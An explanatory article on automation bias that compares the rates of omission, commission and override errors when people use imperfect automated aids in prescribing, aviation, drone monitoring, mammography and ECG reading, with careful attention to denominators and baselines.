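# How often people follow wrong automated advice or miss what an aid fails to flag

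## What are the two errors, and how does each get a probability?

An automated aid is a machine or program that watches for problems, or recommends what to do about them, while a person keeps the final decision. Examples include the warning system in an airliner's cockpit, software that checks a doctor's prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and an AI system that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray. These aids usually make people more accurate, but none of them is always right. When an aid fails, the people using it tend to make one of two errors. They either act on its bad advice or miss a problem that it did not point out.

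Estimating how much safety an aid adds requires a probability for each error. Suppose a hospital has software that catches nine in ten dangerous prescriptions, and doctors who read every order before they sign it. The chance that the tenth reaches the patient depends on how often the doctors catch what the software misses. A doctor who has come to expect an alert may catch it less often than a doctor who has no software.

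### Human reliability analysis

Safety engineers estimate these probabilities using human reliability analysis, a discipline that dates from the 1960s. Simon French and his co-authors recount that early analysts treated a person like any other component that could fail, such as a valve. They traced the consequences of a failure through a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. Much of the method comes from nuclear power. Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* gave analysts procedures and ready-made estimates for errors that could disable a plant's safety equipment, including some made by people checking others' work.

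An analyst begins by writing down a human failure event: a specific way in which a person fails a task, narrow enough to enter a risk model with a probability of its own. "The doctor makes a mistake" is too vague. "The doctor signs an order for a drug to which the patient is allergic, after the software raised no alert" will do. (Specialists have no agreed formal definition, and some slice these events much finer than others.) The probability that goes with the event is the human error probability, or HEP:

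HEP = number of errors ÷ number of opportunities to make that error

The analyst counts errors and opportunities for error under the same stated conditions. A technician who misreads a gauge 3 times in 1,000 readings has a human error probability (HEP) of 0.003 for that gauge, in that lighting and at that pace of work. The figure may not apply to a different control room.

Counts of this kind are scarce, so analysts combine evidence from several sources. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collects evidence from plant operations, simulators, experiments and expert judgement in IDHEAS-DATA. Its IDHEAS-ECA method, which builds on that collection, divides a human action into five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, execution, and coordination between teams. The method calculates the human error probability (HEP) from the ways those functions can fail and the conditions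 that make failure more or less likely.

### Omission, commission and an older vocabulary

The term "automation bias" comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who defined it in 1996 as the habit of using an aid's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies from the same line of research, describes two errors that this habit can produce.

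An omission error is a failure to respond to an event because the aid did not flag it. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice or false alarm even though other available information contradicts it. If a pilot has only the aid to go by, following it is hardly the pilot's error, and the analyst should enter the failure in the risk model as a failure of the aid. Researchers in human-computer interaction usually call accepting wrong AI advice "overreliance."

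A person can also make the opposite error, an override error, by rejecting or ignoring a correct alert or recommendation.

Reliability handbooks were already using both words with different meanings. In the handbooks, an error of omission means skipping a task or a step in it, and an error of commission means performing a step wrongly. (Some lists also count extraneous acts, steps out of order and steps at the wrong time as errors of commission.) An operator who forgets to open a valve makes an omission error in the handbook sense even if no automated aid is involved. A doctor who leaves out a necessary drug because of a false alert makes a commission error in the automation-bias sense, even though the doctor omitted something. An analyst who takes a value for "omission" from an old handbook will therefore get the probability of a different failure. From here on, both words have only the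 automation-bias sense.

### Four cases, and a rate for each

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) report a single experiment that produced all of these errors. They asked 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was plainly wrong for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine mistakes potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

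Every student used three versions of the software. In three scenarios it did no checking, and the students knew this. In three it worked properly, alerting only on the dangerous medicine. In the other three it missed the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert on a safe one. The students had been told beforehand that the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been wrong, and that they should always check against the built-in drug reference. That reference contained the information that contradicted the software's errors, and students could open it from the order screen or from the alert itself.

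A problem is either present or absent, and the aid is either right or wrong about it. That makes four cases, and a person can make one kind of error in each. The rates below come from the totals Lyell and colleagues report.

| The medicine | The aid | The human error | Rate with the aid | Rate on the same task, no aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Wrong: no alert | Omission error: prescribes it | 77.8% (277 of 356) | 49.1% (159 of 324) |
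| Dangerous | Right: alert | Override error: prescribes it anyway | 8.3% (28 of 338) | 49.1% |
| Safe | Wrong: false alert | Commission error: withholds it | 64.3% (229 of 356) | 7.4% (24 of 324) |
| Safe | Right: no alert | Withholds it unprompted | 5.3% (18 of 338) | 7.4% |

The denominators differ because the researchers planned to interrupt the students with a dose calculation in some scenarios, and excluded those scenarios from the analysis if the interruption never came up. Neither the interruptions nor longer lists of medicines had a clear effect on omission or commission errors. The researchers suspect that the long lists were not much harder, since students without an aid missed about half of the dangerous medicines whether the list was short or long.

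Lyell and colleagues count the 8.3% among their omission errors, because a dangerous medicine gets through in both cases. That is a mistake for a risk model, because in an override the person rejected a correct alert (students typically cited the patient's condition or usual dose), whereas in an omission error there was no alert to reject. Merging the two would also hide that a correct alert cut the share of dangerous medicines that got through from 49.1% to 8.3%.

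Lyell and colleagues say explicitly that these figures are not estimates for a working hospital. Their participants were students, few of whom had any training in such systems, and no real patients were at risk. The aid was wrong in half of the scenarios where it was switched on, which is more often than any hospital would tolerate.

### Why each error needs its own event

Omission and commission errors need separate probabilities, rather than one for "the doctor relies on the aid when it is wrong", because they have different denominators. An omission error can only happen when the aid misses something, and a commission error can only happen when the aid raises a false alarm or gives a wrong recommendation. An aid rarely makes these two kinds of mistake equally often.

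Suppose a hospital has 1,000 orders, 20 of them dangerous, and its software misses 2 of the dangerous orders and raises false alerts on 49 of the 980 safe ones. Aid reliability, the share of cases in which the aid is right, is then 94.9%, and failure prevalence, the share in which it is wrong, is 5.1%. Neither figure shows that the doctors have 2 opportunities for an omission error and 49 for a commission error. At the students' rates, which are used here only for the arithmetic and should not be expected on a real ward, the doctors would make one or two omission errors and about 32 commission errors. The pooled error rate would be about 65% over the 51 opportunities, but it would depend almost entirely on the false alerts and show very little about the dangerous orders. If the vendor then makes the alerts less sensitive, the software will raise fewer false alerts and miss more dangerous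 orders, and the pooled rate may hardly change while the risk to patients changes considerably.

The consequences also differ, because the patient gets a harmful drug after an omission error and goes without a needed one after a commission error. In the experiment, the students failed to prescribe 440 necessary medicines, 229 of them after a false alert. Which outcome is worse depends on the drug and the patient, so a risk model needs a separate branch for each.

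The remedies also differ. When an alert is false, the doctor can check its one claim about one medicine against a reference. When the aid misses a problem, nothing prompts the doctor to check. The only protection is to examine every order as though the software were not there. Lyell and colleagues advise this, but a busy doctor has every reason to skip it, and people monitor reliable aids poorly. In the NRC's terms, an omission error is mostly a failure of detection, while a commission error is more often a failure of understanding or decision-making, since the person has seen the alert and draws the wrong conclusion from it. An analyst using the NRC's method would therefore work from different failure modes for each error and have no reason to expect the same HEP.

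### Cases that do not sort themselves

The table assumes an aid that either raises an alert or stays quiet. Many aids, especially AI systems, produce an output in every case, which makes it harder to distinguish a miss from bad advice.

Suppose that an AI system labels a cancer "benign" and the radiologist agrees. This fits the definition of a commission error, because the radiologist accepted a specific false claim about the scan against the evidence of the image. By Skitka's wording it also looks like an omission error, since the radiologist missed a problem that the aid failed to detect, and "benign" is neither a warning nor an instruction. Commission seems the better category, because the opportunity for error arises each time the system issues a false label. The analyst should still record the consequence as an untreated cancer, which is usually associated with omission. It is most important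 to settle the rule before counting. Some displays will be borderline under any rule, such as a program that prints "no findings" under every scan it does not flag, which gives the radiologist little more information than a blank display would.

When a prompt is in the wrong place, the reader's response can be scored in two ways. A program might mark harmless tissue in one corner of a mammogram and miss a cancer in another, which gives the reader an opportunity for each error. If she rejects the false mark and passes the film as clear, she makes only an omission error. If she calls the patient back because of the false mark, she makes a commission error, but the patient may still get the right treatment by luck. That callback counts as a success when scored per patient, but as one or two failures when scored per location. Both methods are defensible, but a rate from one does not belong in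 a risk model that uses the other.

The prescribing experiment also has this structure. Every faulty scenario combined a missing alert with a false alert on another medicine, so 77.8% is the omission rate for students who also had a false alert to deal with. The false alert may have drawn their attention away from the dangerous drug, or it may have made some of them more careful by showing that the software was unreliable. The experiment cannot separate these effects from the effect of a missing alert alone, so analysts should be somewhat cautious about applying the figure to an aid that only fails to raise an alert.

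Scoring rules can also change the rates. In her first study for NASA, Skitka counted an omission error only if the participant made no response to an event that the aid had missed, since any response, even a wrong one, showed that the person had noticed. Lyell and colleagues required students to leave out the dangerous medicine or correct the order, for instance by lowering a harmful dose. A student who felt uneasy about a drug but prescribed it anyway would therefore count as having missed the danger.

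### Three measures that people confuse

Even with the errors sorted, researchers report them on three different scales.

The conditional error rate is the share of cases in which the person errs, counting only cases in which the aid was wrong. The excess error rate is the conditional error rate minus the unaided baseline, in percentage points. The unaided baseline is the error rate on the same cases when people work without the aid. Some researchers instead report the share of people who switched to a wrong answer after seeing the advice, among those who were right at the start. This requires people to answer both before and after they see the advice.

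These measures can differ widely. In an invented example, 100 doctors judge a case on their own, and 60 get it right. They then see wrong advice. Of the 60 who were right, 24 change to the wrong answer. Of the 40 who were wrong, 4 change to the right one, since even bad advice can make people think again. At the end, 60 doctors are wrong. The conditional error rate is 60%, the excess error rate is 20 percentage points, and the share of correct answers lost is 24 out of 60, or 40%. The 60% figure overstates how many doctors the advice misled, because 36 of the 60 who ended up wrong were already wrong before they saw it.

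In the prescribing experiment, the conditional error rates were 77.8% for omission and 64.3% for commission, compared with unaided baselines of 49.1% and 7.4%. The faulty aid therefore added 28.7 points to the omission rate and 56.9 points to the commission rate. Students made omission errors more often, but the aid caused far more of the commission errors. Most of the students who prescribed a dangerous drug when the software gave no alert would have prescribed it without the software too.

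Skitka gave 80 undergraduates a simplified flying task with 100 events to respond to, and half the students had an aid that failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). The 41% conditional rate is roughly half that of the medical students, but the excess over the unaided group, about 38 points, is larger because the task was easy for anyone watching the gauges. Comparing only the conditional rates would wrongly suggest that the aid did more harm in the hospital system than in the simulated cockpit.

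She did not calculate an excess for commission errors, reasoning that they are logically possible only when there is an aid to obey. That is true if the error means obeying the aid. But people can also press a button that no gauge calls for, or withhold a safe drug, without being prompted, and Lyell and colleagues counted how often they did. Their approach is more useful for a risk model, because without a baseline we can't tell how many of the wrong actions would have happened anyway.

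They write that students missed "28.7% more" errors with the faulty aid and made "56.9% more" commission errors, but these figures are differences in percentage points. Reading them as relative increases would give an omission rate of 63% instead of the actual 77.8%, and a commission rate of under 12% instead of 64.3%. The abstract also gives commission errors as 65.8%, 53.5% and 51.7% in the three kinds of scenario. These look like error rates but are differences from the baseline; the rates were 69.2%, 59.5% and 64.2%. However, the reported 86.6% increase in prescribing errors with incorrect alerts is a relative change, from 320 errors to 597. Those totals include mistakes unrelated to alerts, mostly transcription errors, and the omission and commission errors among them come from 356 scenarios with the faulty aid and 324 without one.

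We can't calculate the exact share of correct answers lost in this experiment, because the students did not prescribe first and then see the alerts. Lyell and colleagues cite an earlier study of family doctors that tested for such losses and found them. The published rates give only a minimum. Students caught 50.9% of the dangerous medicines without an aid and 22.2% with the faulty aid. This net loss of 28.7 points out of 50.9 means that the faulty aid undid at least 56% of the successes, and more if it helped anyone succeed where they would otherwise have failed.

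For a branch of a risk model, the analyst needs the conditional error rate. In the hospital with 20 dangerous orders, doctors with no software would let about 10 through, again at the students' rates. With the software, they let through about 3, made up of 1.6 of the 2 that it misses and 1.5 of the 18 that it catches, where they override it. An analyst who treated the doctor as an independent check would apply the unaided error rate of 49.1% to the 2 missed orders, expect 1 to get through, and understate that branch by more than a third. The excess error rate measures how much of the failure on that branch is due to the aid, so it should be used to compare designs. On the safe orders, the software makes results slightly worse. Counting both false alerts and unprompted decisions, doctors withhold about 81 needed medicines with the software, compared with about 73 without it.

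## How often do pilots and drone operators act on wrong automated cues?

Much of the early evidence on automation bias comes from pilots in flight simulators, where researchers can stage the same failure for every pilot while the other instruments read correctly. But professional pilots are hard to recruit, so most of the error rates come from studies of a few dozen people, and one of the best-known rates is based on a single staged event per pilot.

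### Wrong engines and false fires

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave crews an engine emergency and either a paper checklist or an electronic one that sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. The electronic checklist pointed to the wrong engine. Of the crews using it, 75% shut that engine down, compared with 25% of the crews using paper, an increase of 50 percentage points over the unaided baseline.

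Percentages are hard to use without counts, though. A result of 75% against 25% could mean three crews in four against one in four, or 15 in 20 against 5 in 20. If the checklist made no difference, a gap that wide would still appear about half the time with groups of four, but less than once in 200 times with groups of 20. The trade publication Aviation Today also describes the result as crews shutting down "an engine", without saying it was the wrong one. These are different human failure events, because a crew that shuts down its good engine and keeps the damaged one running is in far more danger than a crew that shuts down a damaged engine too early.

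Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested commercial pilots who were used to "glass" cockpits, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers programmed the crew alerting system, the screen that announces faults, to report a nonexistent engine fire. Before the flights, they had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real one.

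Every pilot shut down the engine (Aviation Today reported "virtually all"). Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

If 25 pilots, a typical sample for work with professionals, each receive one false engine-fire message and all shut down the engine, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 86% to 100%. If one of them holds back, it runs from 80% to almost 100%. The rate for this warning is therefore very probably high. But the interval accounts only for chance in which pilots took part, not for the choice of warning. An engine fire is urgent and frightening, and pilots train to respond to it quickly. A false warning about cabin temperature might produce a much lower rate, and adding more pilots to the fire scenario would not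 reveal that difference. An analyst can fairly use the result to estimate how often pilots shut down an engine on a false fire message, but should be wary of using it for false alarms in general.

The same pilots also missed 55% of the events that the automation failed to handle or announce. Nobody flew the scenarios without the automation, so there is no unaided rate to compare this with. The students in Skitka's study rarely missed such events unless they had an aid, which suggests that the automation caused most of the pilots' omissions. However, the students were not pilots, and their task was simpler.

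### Cues that were never there

After the false fire warning, 67% of the pilots recalled confirming signs that had not appeared, which researchers call phantom memory. These pilots believed they had checked for a fire and confirmed it, which complicates the obvious explanation of a commission error, that the pilot skips the check.

This could happen in at least two ways. A pilot who expects signs of fire may misread a normal gauge at the time. Or the pilot may act on the message alone and later misremember seeing other signs, since an engine shutdown normally follows several signs of fire. What pilots recall after the flight cannot show which happened. The difference matters for design because a prompt to check the other gauges might help pilots who skip the check, but would do little for those who misread a normal gauge.

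The researchers had also told some of the pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this made no significant difference to their errors. Looking back over the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may prevent errors, or careful pilots may just be more likely both to check and to describe themselves as accountable.

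Mosier and colleagues (2001) put professional two-pilot crews through similar scenarios and found that automation bias and false memories of an engine fire persisted in crews when compared with pilots flying alone. These results are a poor basis for treating the two pilots' errors as independent. If they were independent and each pilot missed 55% of the automation's failures, both would miss only about 30%. But both pilots see the same screen and have learned to expect the same reliable system, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the other. Training against automation bias and on-screen prompts to verify had no measurable effect on these crews.

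### Advice about ice, with a baseline

Research on in-flight icing gives a better estimate because it included an unaided group and several failures per pilot. Ice can build up on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. Ice on either surface can cause a stall, in which that surface stops producing enough lift. The two conditions need roughly opposite control inputs, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the problem worse.

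Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 commercial pilots each fly 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had none. Nine pilots flew without an aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do about it. The aid was right 70% of the time, so each pilot who had one saw it fail on about six of the 20 approaches.

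Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% when the aid gave accurate information, and 89% when it gave inaccurate information. Inaccurate information therefore raised the stall rate by 59 percentage points, while accurate information lowered it by 12. About a third of the stalls with inaccurate information would probably have happened without the aid.

On these figures, the aid reduces stalls only if it is right more than about 83% of the time. At 70% reliability, pilots would stall in 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%, or about 39% of cases, compared with 30% without the aid. This assumes that pilots would respond to each piece of advice in the same way whatever the aid's reliability. They may well not, since a more reliable aid gives them less reason to doubt it, and the break-even point would then be higher.

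How much of the 89% is human error is debatable, because it depends on what evidence the pilots had that the aid was wrong. The simulator gave them some by shaking the controls or the airframe as real ice would, but few pilots are practised at recognising those signs. In a survey from the same research programme, 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they detect ice mainly by looking for it, and a pilot cannot see the tailplane from the cockpit. (Only about 6% of the pilots who received the survey replied.) Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong advice did the most damage when the icing condition was unfamiliar, which is when pilots have the least evidence to check the advice against. In a risk model, 89% is a reasonable probability that the aircraft stalls given wrong advice about ice, but it is too high for the probability that a pilot ignores clear evidence.

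Wrong advice also harmed performance more with the command display than with the status display. This makes sense, since a status display shows only where the ice is, so the pilot must still work out a response and may notice while doing so that something does not fit. The researchers suggested command displays for emergencies that leave no time to think, and status displays when there is time or when a wrong action would be disastrous.

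The evidence for that recommendation is weaker than it first appears. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested the same kind of aid with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches, and did not replicate the difference between the displays. The earlier experiment had nine pilots per group, so the difference may have come from which pilots were in each group. In McGuirl and Sarter's main comparison, half of the instructors knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half also saw its confidence in its current judgement, updated as they flew. The pilots who saw the confidence had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. So an analyst should not apply the 89% to an aid that shows when it is unsure. This holds only if the confidence is informative, since high confidence in a wrong judgement would give pilots another reason to follow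 it.

Pilots can accept bad advice even when they have plenty of time, as in flight planning. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots one of three versions of a computer tool for changing a route in flight. With the simplest version, pilots sketched their own routes and saw the consequences. Another let them ask for a route that met their constraints, and the third proposed a route immediately. Some of the computer's proposals were poor because it took too little account of uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who saw such a proposal at the start were more likely to choose it than pilots who had begun with their own sketches, perhaps because seeing one answer first narrows the search for others. The result is hard to turn into an HEP, because whether a route is "poor" is a matter of expert judgement and some pilots will have had decent reasons for choosing it.

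### Drones: false alarms and misses

Drone pilots often watch a camera image, a map and the aircraft's instruments together, and alerts are valuable because nobody can look at everything. Researchers studying these alerts use two terms from the psychologist Joachim Meyer. Compliance is responding when the alert sounds, and reliance is assuming that all is well when it is silent. Complying with a false alarm is a commission error, and relying on the aid when it has missed something leads to an omission error.

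In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone. The pilots followed a route, searched the ground for camouflaged targets, reported on them, and watched gauges for system failures. They had 30 seconds to notice each of the ten failures before a loud alarm announced that they had missed it. One group had no aid, and one had an aid that was always right. The other two groups had aids that made four mistakes each, mostly false alarms in one group and mostly misses in the other. Pilots with an aid knew whether it was perfect and, if not, which kind of mistake it mostly made.

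| Aid | Failures detected, low workload | Failures detected, high workload | Delay before first look at the gauges, high workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% | 19 s after the failure |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 4.5 s after the alert |
| 3 false alarms, 1 miss | 100% | 42% | 16 s after the alert |
| 3 misses, 1 false alarm | 100% | 58% | 4.0 s after the alert |

Pilots caught every failure when they were only steering, whichever aid they had, but when they were also inspecting a target, they did far worse with either imperfect aid than with no aid. The groups were small. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests, the main analyses included about 30 pilots, or seven or eight per group.

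The 42% and 58% combine failures that the aid announced with failures that it did not, so subtracting them from 100% does not give omission rates. With the false-alarm-prone aid, only one failure in ten went unannounced, so most of the failures that pilots missed must have come with a correct alert. If five of the ten failures came under high workload, including the unannounced one, pilots missed 2.9 of those five on average. At least 1.9 of the missed failures had an alert, so pilots failed to act in time on nearly half of the four correct alerts. These were override errors, which pilots had learned to make from the aid's earlier false alarms.

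The pilots' eye movements support this reading. Pilots with the aid that mostly raised false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, then spent several more checking whether it was true. Those with the miss-prone aid looked within 4 seconds. When the workload was low, they spent 18.6% of their viewing time on the gauges, compared with 13.0% for pilots with no aid, because they did not trust the aid to alert them to every problem. Wickens and colleagues point out that the extra watching did not improve their detection.

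The best source for separate rates of the two errors is a simpler laboratory task. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked 32 undergraduates to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while checking a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. Each student had 80 scored trials, and the gauge went out of range (a failure) in 40. One imperfect aid signalled every failure but raised false alarms on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. Another raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Students reported a failure on 35% of the false alarms and did not report 5% of the failures the aid missed. Students with a perfect aid reported a non-existent failure on 7% of the trials on which it gave no alarm. With that as a rough baseline, false alarms would have raised the rate of wrongly reported failures by somewhere below 30 percentage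 points.

Those rates are much lower than the airline pilots' 100% and 55%, but they don't show that undergraduates monitor more carefully. The students knew in advance which way their aid erred, learned after each trial whether they had been right, and met 32 failures of the same kind. Users of an aid that misses four failures in five also have to watch the gauge themselves, whereas the pilots had a warning system that is almost always right in their work. Each set of rates applies to the kind of aid tested, so the pilots' figures are more relevant to a certified cockpit system, despite the small samples.

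Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses because they weaken both compliance and reliance. Wickens and Colcombe came closer to the opposite view in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Their student pilots steered while watching a traffic display that warned of possible collisions. When the researchers lowered the alert threshold, so that the aid made four false alarms for each miss instead of one, pilots complied less but steered better and judged conflicts more accurately. One possible reason is that converging aircraft become easier to judge as they get closer, so a pilot who hesitates over an alert may decide better, whereas a drone pilot who hesitates over a failing system just loses time. There is probably no general answer to which error does more harm, so an analyst should consider how delay affects the job at hand.

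Recent work has mostly confirmed the older pattern. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor drones with a collision-avoidance aid. False alarms may have mattered more than misses in earlier studies only because they were easier to notice, so the researchers made both errors equally noticeable. Trust then fell by a similar amount for each, but people complied less with the aid prone to false alarms and relied less on the one prone to misses. In *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a talk on the same experiment, Yamani (2025) reported that trust helped explain the changes in compliance but not those in reliance. If that holds up, asking operators how much they trust an aid would be a poor way to predict omission errors. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2026) examined whether stated trust matches actual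 use among 17 military aviators.

However, compliance and reliance rates cannot be used directly in a risk model. Yamani defines compliance as agreement with the aid when there is a signal, which includes correctly following true alerts. A compliance rate of 80% could mean that operators followed every true alert and few false ones, or that they followed 80% of each. Yamani also acknowledges that aids with error rates of about 30% are unrealistic, and his group has moved on to more reliable ones.

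### Accident and incident reports

Reports from real flights avoid most of the objections to simulators because the pilots are at work, the aids are the ones airlines use, and the danger is real. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam when a faulty altimeter wrongly showed it almost at ground level. The automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, as it would for a landing. Although their instruments showed the speed falling, the pilots did not notice until it was too late to recover, and nine people died. An accident investigation can establish that an error is possible, how it unfolded, and which conditions contributed. It can also reveal failures that nobody had thought to include in a risk model.

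Accident and incident reports cannot show how likely pilots are to act on a false warning. Suppose an airline has ten reports of pilots shutting down an engine on a false warning. If there were 12 false warnings in the period, the commission rate is 83%. If there were 1,000, it is 1%. The reports don't give that total, because warnings that pilots correctly disregard are mostly not recorded. The flight recorder from the Amsterdam accident also held data from earlier flights, and the same altimeter fault had appeared on two of them, after which the crews had landed safely. That gives one failure in three for that aircraft, but this figure is biased too, since nobody would have examined the recorder if the third crew had also landed safely.

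The count of errors is also unreliable. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots and others. People have more reason to report a frightening event than a dull one, and an omission error that causes no harm may never be noticed, even by the pilot. Phantom memory also distorts the reports, because a pilot who falsely remembers several signs of fire will report a fire rather than a false warning that he obeyed. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites harms from automation bias that range from false legal accusations to deaths. These cases are good evidence that the problem extends beyond aviation, but they can't show how often it occurs, because the total number of decisions made with automated aids is again unknown.

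Flight recorders could fill part of the gap. Many airlines already collect data from routine flights, so an analyst could in principle count the warnings and record what the crew did after each one. Someone would still have to establish whether each warning was false and what else the pilots could have seen at the time.

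## How often do clinicians accept wrong diagnoses and prescribing advice?

Hospitals keep X-rays and heart tracings on file, so researchers can re-examine them years later and establish where an aid was wrong. Researchers can also have people read the same records with and without the aid. Medical research therefore has more data than aviation research on how people perform without an aid, and it includes some error rates from routine patient care.

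### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a human reader decides whether to call the woman back for tests. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms with the software's output. Half of the sets contained a cancer, and the researchers chose them so that the software was wrong about half of those cancers. The results surprised the researchers, so they showed the same mammograms to 19 other readers without the software's output.

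Readers using the software missed 79% of the cancers it had left unmarked, while unaided readers missed 54%, a difference of 25 percentage points. False prompts had little effect. The two groups were different people, and the researchers added the second only after seeing the first group's results, so some of the 25-point difference may reflect who was in each group.

A recent experiment avoids that problem because the same people read the images with and without AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal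 rather than an established effect because there were only 60 examinations and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

The excess in this experiment was 32 points. In the prescribing experiment with medical students, it was 29 points for dangerous drugs that raised no alert. Across three medical experiments, the excess for omission errors ranged from 25 to 32 points. The conditional rates varied more, from 61% to 79%, largely because the cases were not equally hard. All three experiments used aids that failed much more often than a hospital would accept, so their similar results do not show that the excess would be the same in routine work.

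According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked fewer times and more briefly when the AI had missed a cancer, which may explain why they missed more cancers. False marks did much less harm. Readers still cleared most of the healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). A false mark, like a false drug alert, is easy to check because it points to one spot. This advantage probably disappears when the AI judges the image as a whole, since Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists often adopted a wrong overall risk category.

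In a single-centre study, six breast radiologists showed an intermediate rate of automation bias, at 36.1% of cases in which the researchers had deliberately made the AI's output wrong, according to Human-AI Coevolution, a website that collects research on how people use AI. The rate fell to about 17% when the radiologists also saw which parts of the image had most influenced the AI. With so few readers, one or two unusually trusting radiologists could account for much of the difference.

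AI can cause these errors and still help overall if it misses few cancers. Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a randomised trial with 105,934 Swedish women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people. Cancers missed at screening tend to surface before the next round, and cancers found between rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

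### Prescriptions changed from right to wrong

Some researchers ask clinicians for an answer before showing them the advice, which shows who changed their mind. In *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2014), 26 British general practitioners prescribed for 20 invented patients. After each prescription they saw simulated computer advice, which was wrong for six of the patients, and could then change their answer.

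The doctors changed a right prescription to a wrong one in 5.2% of all cases, and a wrong one to a right one in 13.1%. With the aid, their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, even though it was wrong 30% of the time.

Much of the gap between the 5.2% and the 64% commission rate from the prescribing experiment comes from the denominator. The 5.2% represents about 27 changes from a right answer to a wrong one in 520 cases, but the advice was wrong in only 156 of those cases. If all 27 changes followed wrong advice, the doctors made such a change in 17% of the cases where the advice could have misled them. If they were also initially right in half of those 156 cases, as they were overall, they gave up about 34% of their right answers after wrong advice.

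Reviews of this literature are hard to use for the same reason. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues in which clinicians changed right answers to wrong ones in 6% to 11% of cases. Their own rate was 7%, and they take the similarity as a sign that automation bias is fairly stable across medical specialties. But these rates are shares of all cases, so they depend on how often the aid was wrong as well as on how clinicians responded. Two groups of doctors who respond identically to bad advice will produce different rates if one group's aid is wrong twice as often.

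The same paper cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera for the estimate that wrong computer advice makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so it would raise an unaided error rate of 40% to about 50%, and one of 10% to about 13%. The estimate would have been far too low for the medical students, who withheld safe drugs nearly nine times as often after false alerts as without the software, so an error rate from a similar task is a better guide than this pooled figure.

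### Computer-read heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and most ECG machines also print a computer-generated diagnosis. Doctors have worked with these diagnoses for decades, so ECGs provide the best evidence from real practice.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Tsai and colleagues (2003), who gave medical residents two equally difficult sets of ECGs, one with the computer's diagnosis and one without. A correct diagnosis raised the residents' accuracy from 53% to 68%, and an incorrect one lowered it from 57% to 48%. The residents were therefore wrong 52% of the time when they saw an incorrect diagnosis, compared with 43% without it. Some of these errors may have differed from the computer's, so 52% is an upper limit on how often the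 residents followed its incorrect diagnosis.

On these figures, accuracy rises 15 points when the computer is right and falls 9 points when it is wrong, so the computer improves accuracy overall if it is right more than about 38% of the time. On the same assumptions, the aid that advised pilots about ice had to be right about 83% of the time to break even.

Other wrong readings have misled doctors much more. In an experiment by Hillson and colleagues (1995), also described by Lindow and colleagues, the computer misread the heart rhythm on two ECGs. Only 24% of the primary care physicians corrected one error, and 10% corrected the other. With only two ECGs, these percentages may reflect the difficulty of those tracings more than how doctors usually behave.

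A false computer diagnosis can also change how doctors treat a patient without noticeably changing how they read the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents read a case description and an ECG and then chose a treatment. Some of the printouts carried a false computer diagnosis of acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The false diagnosis did not significantly change how the residents read the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others.

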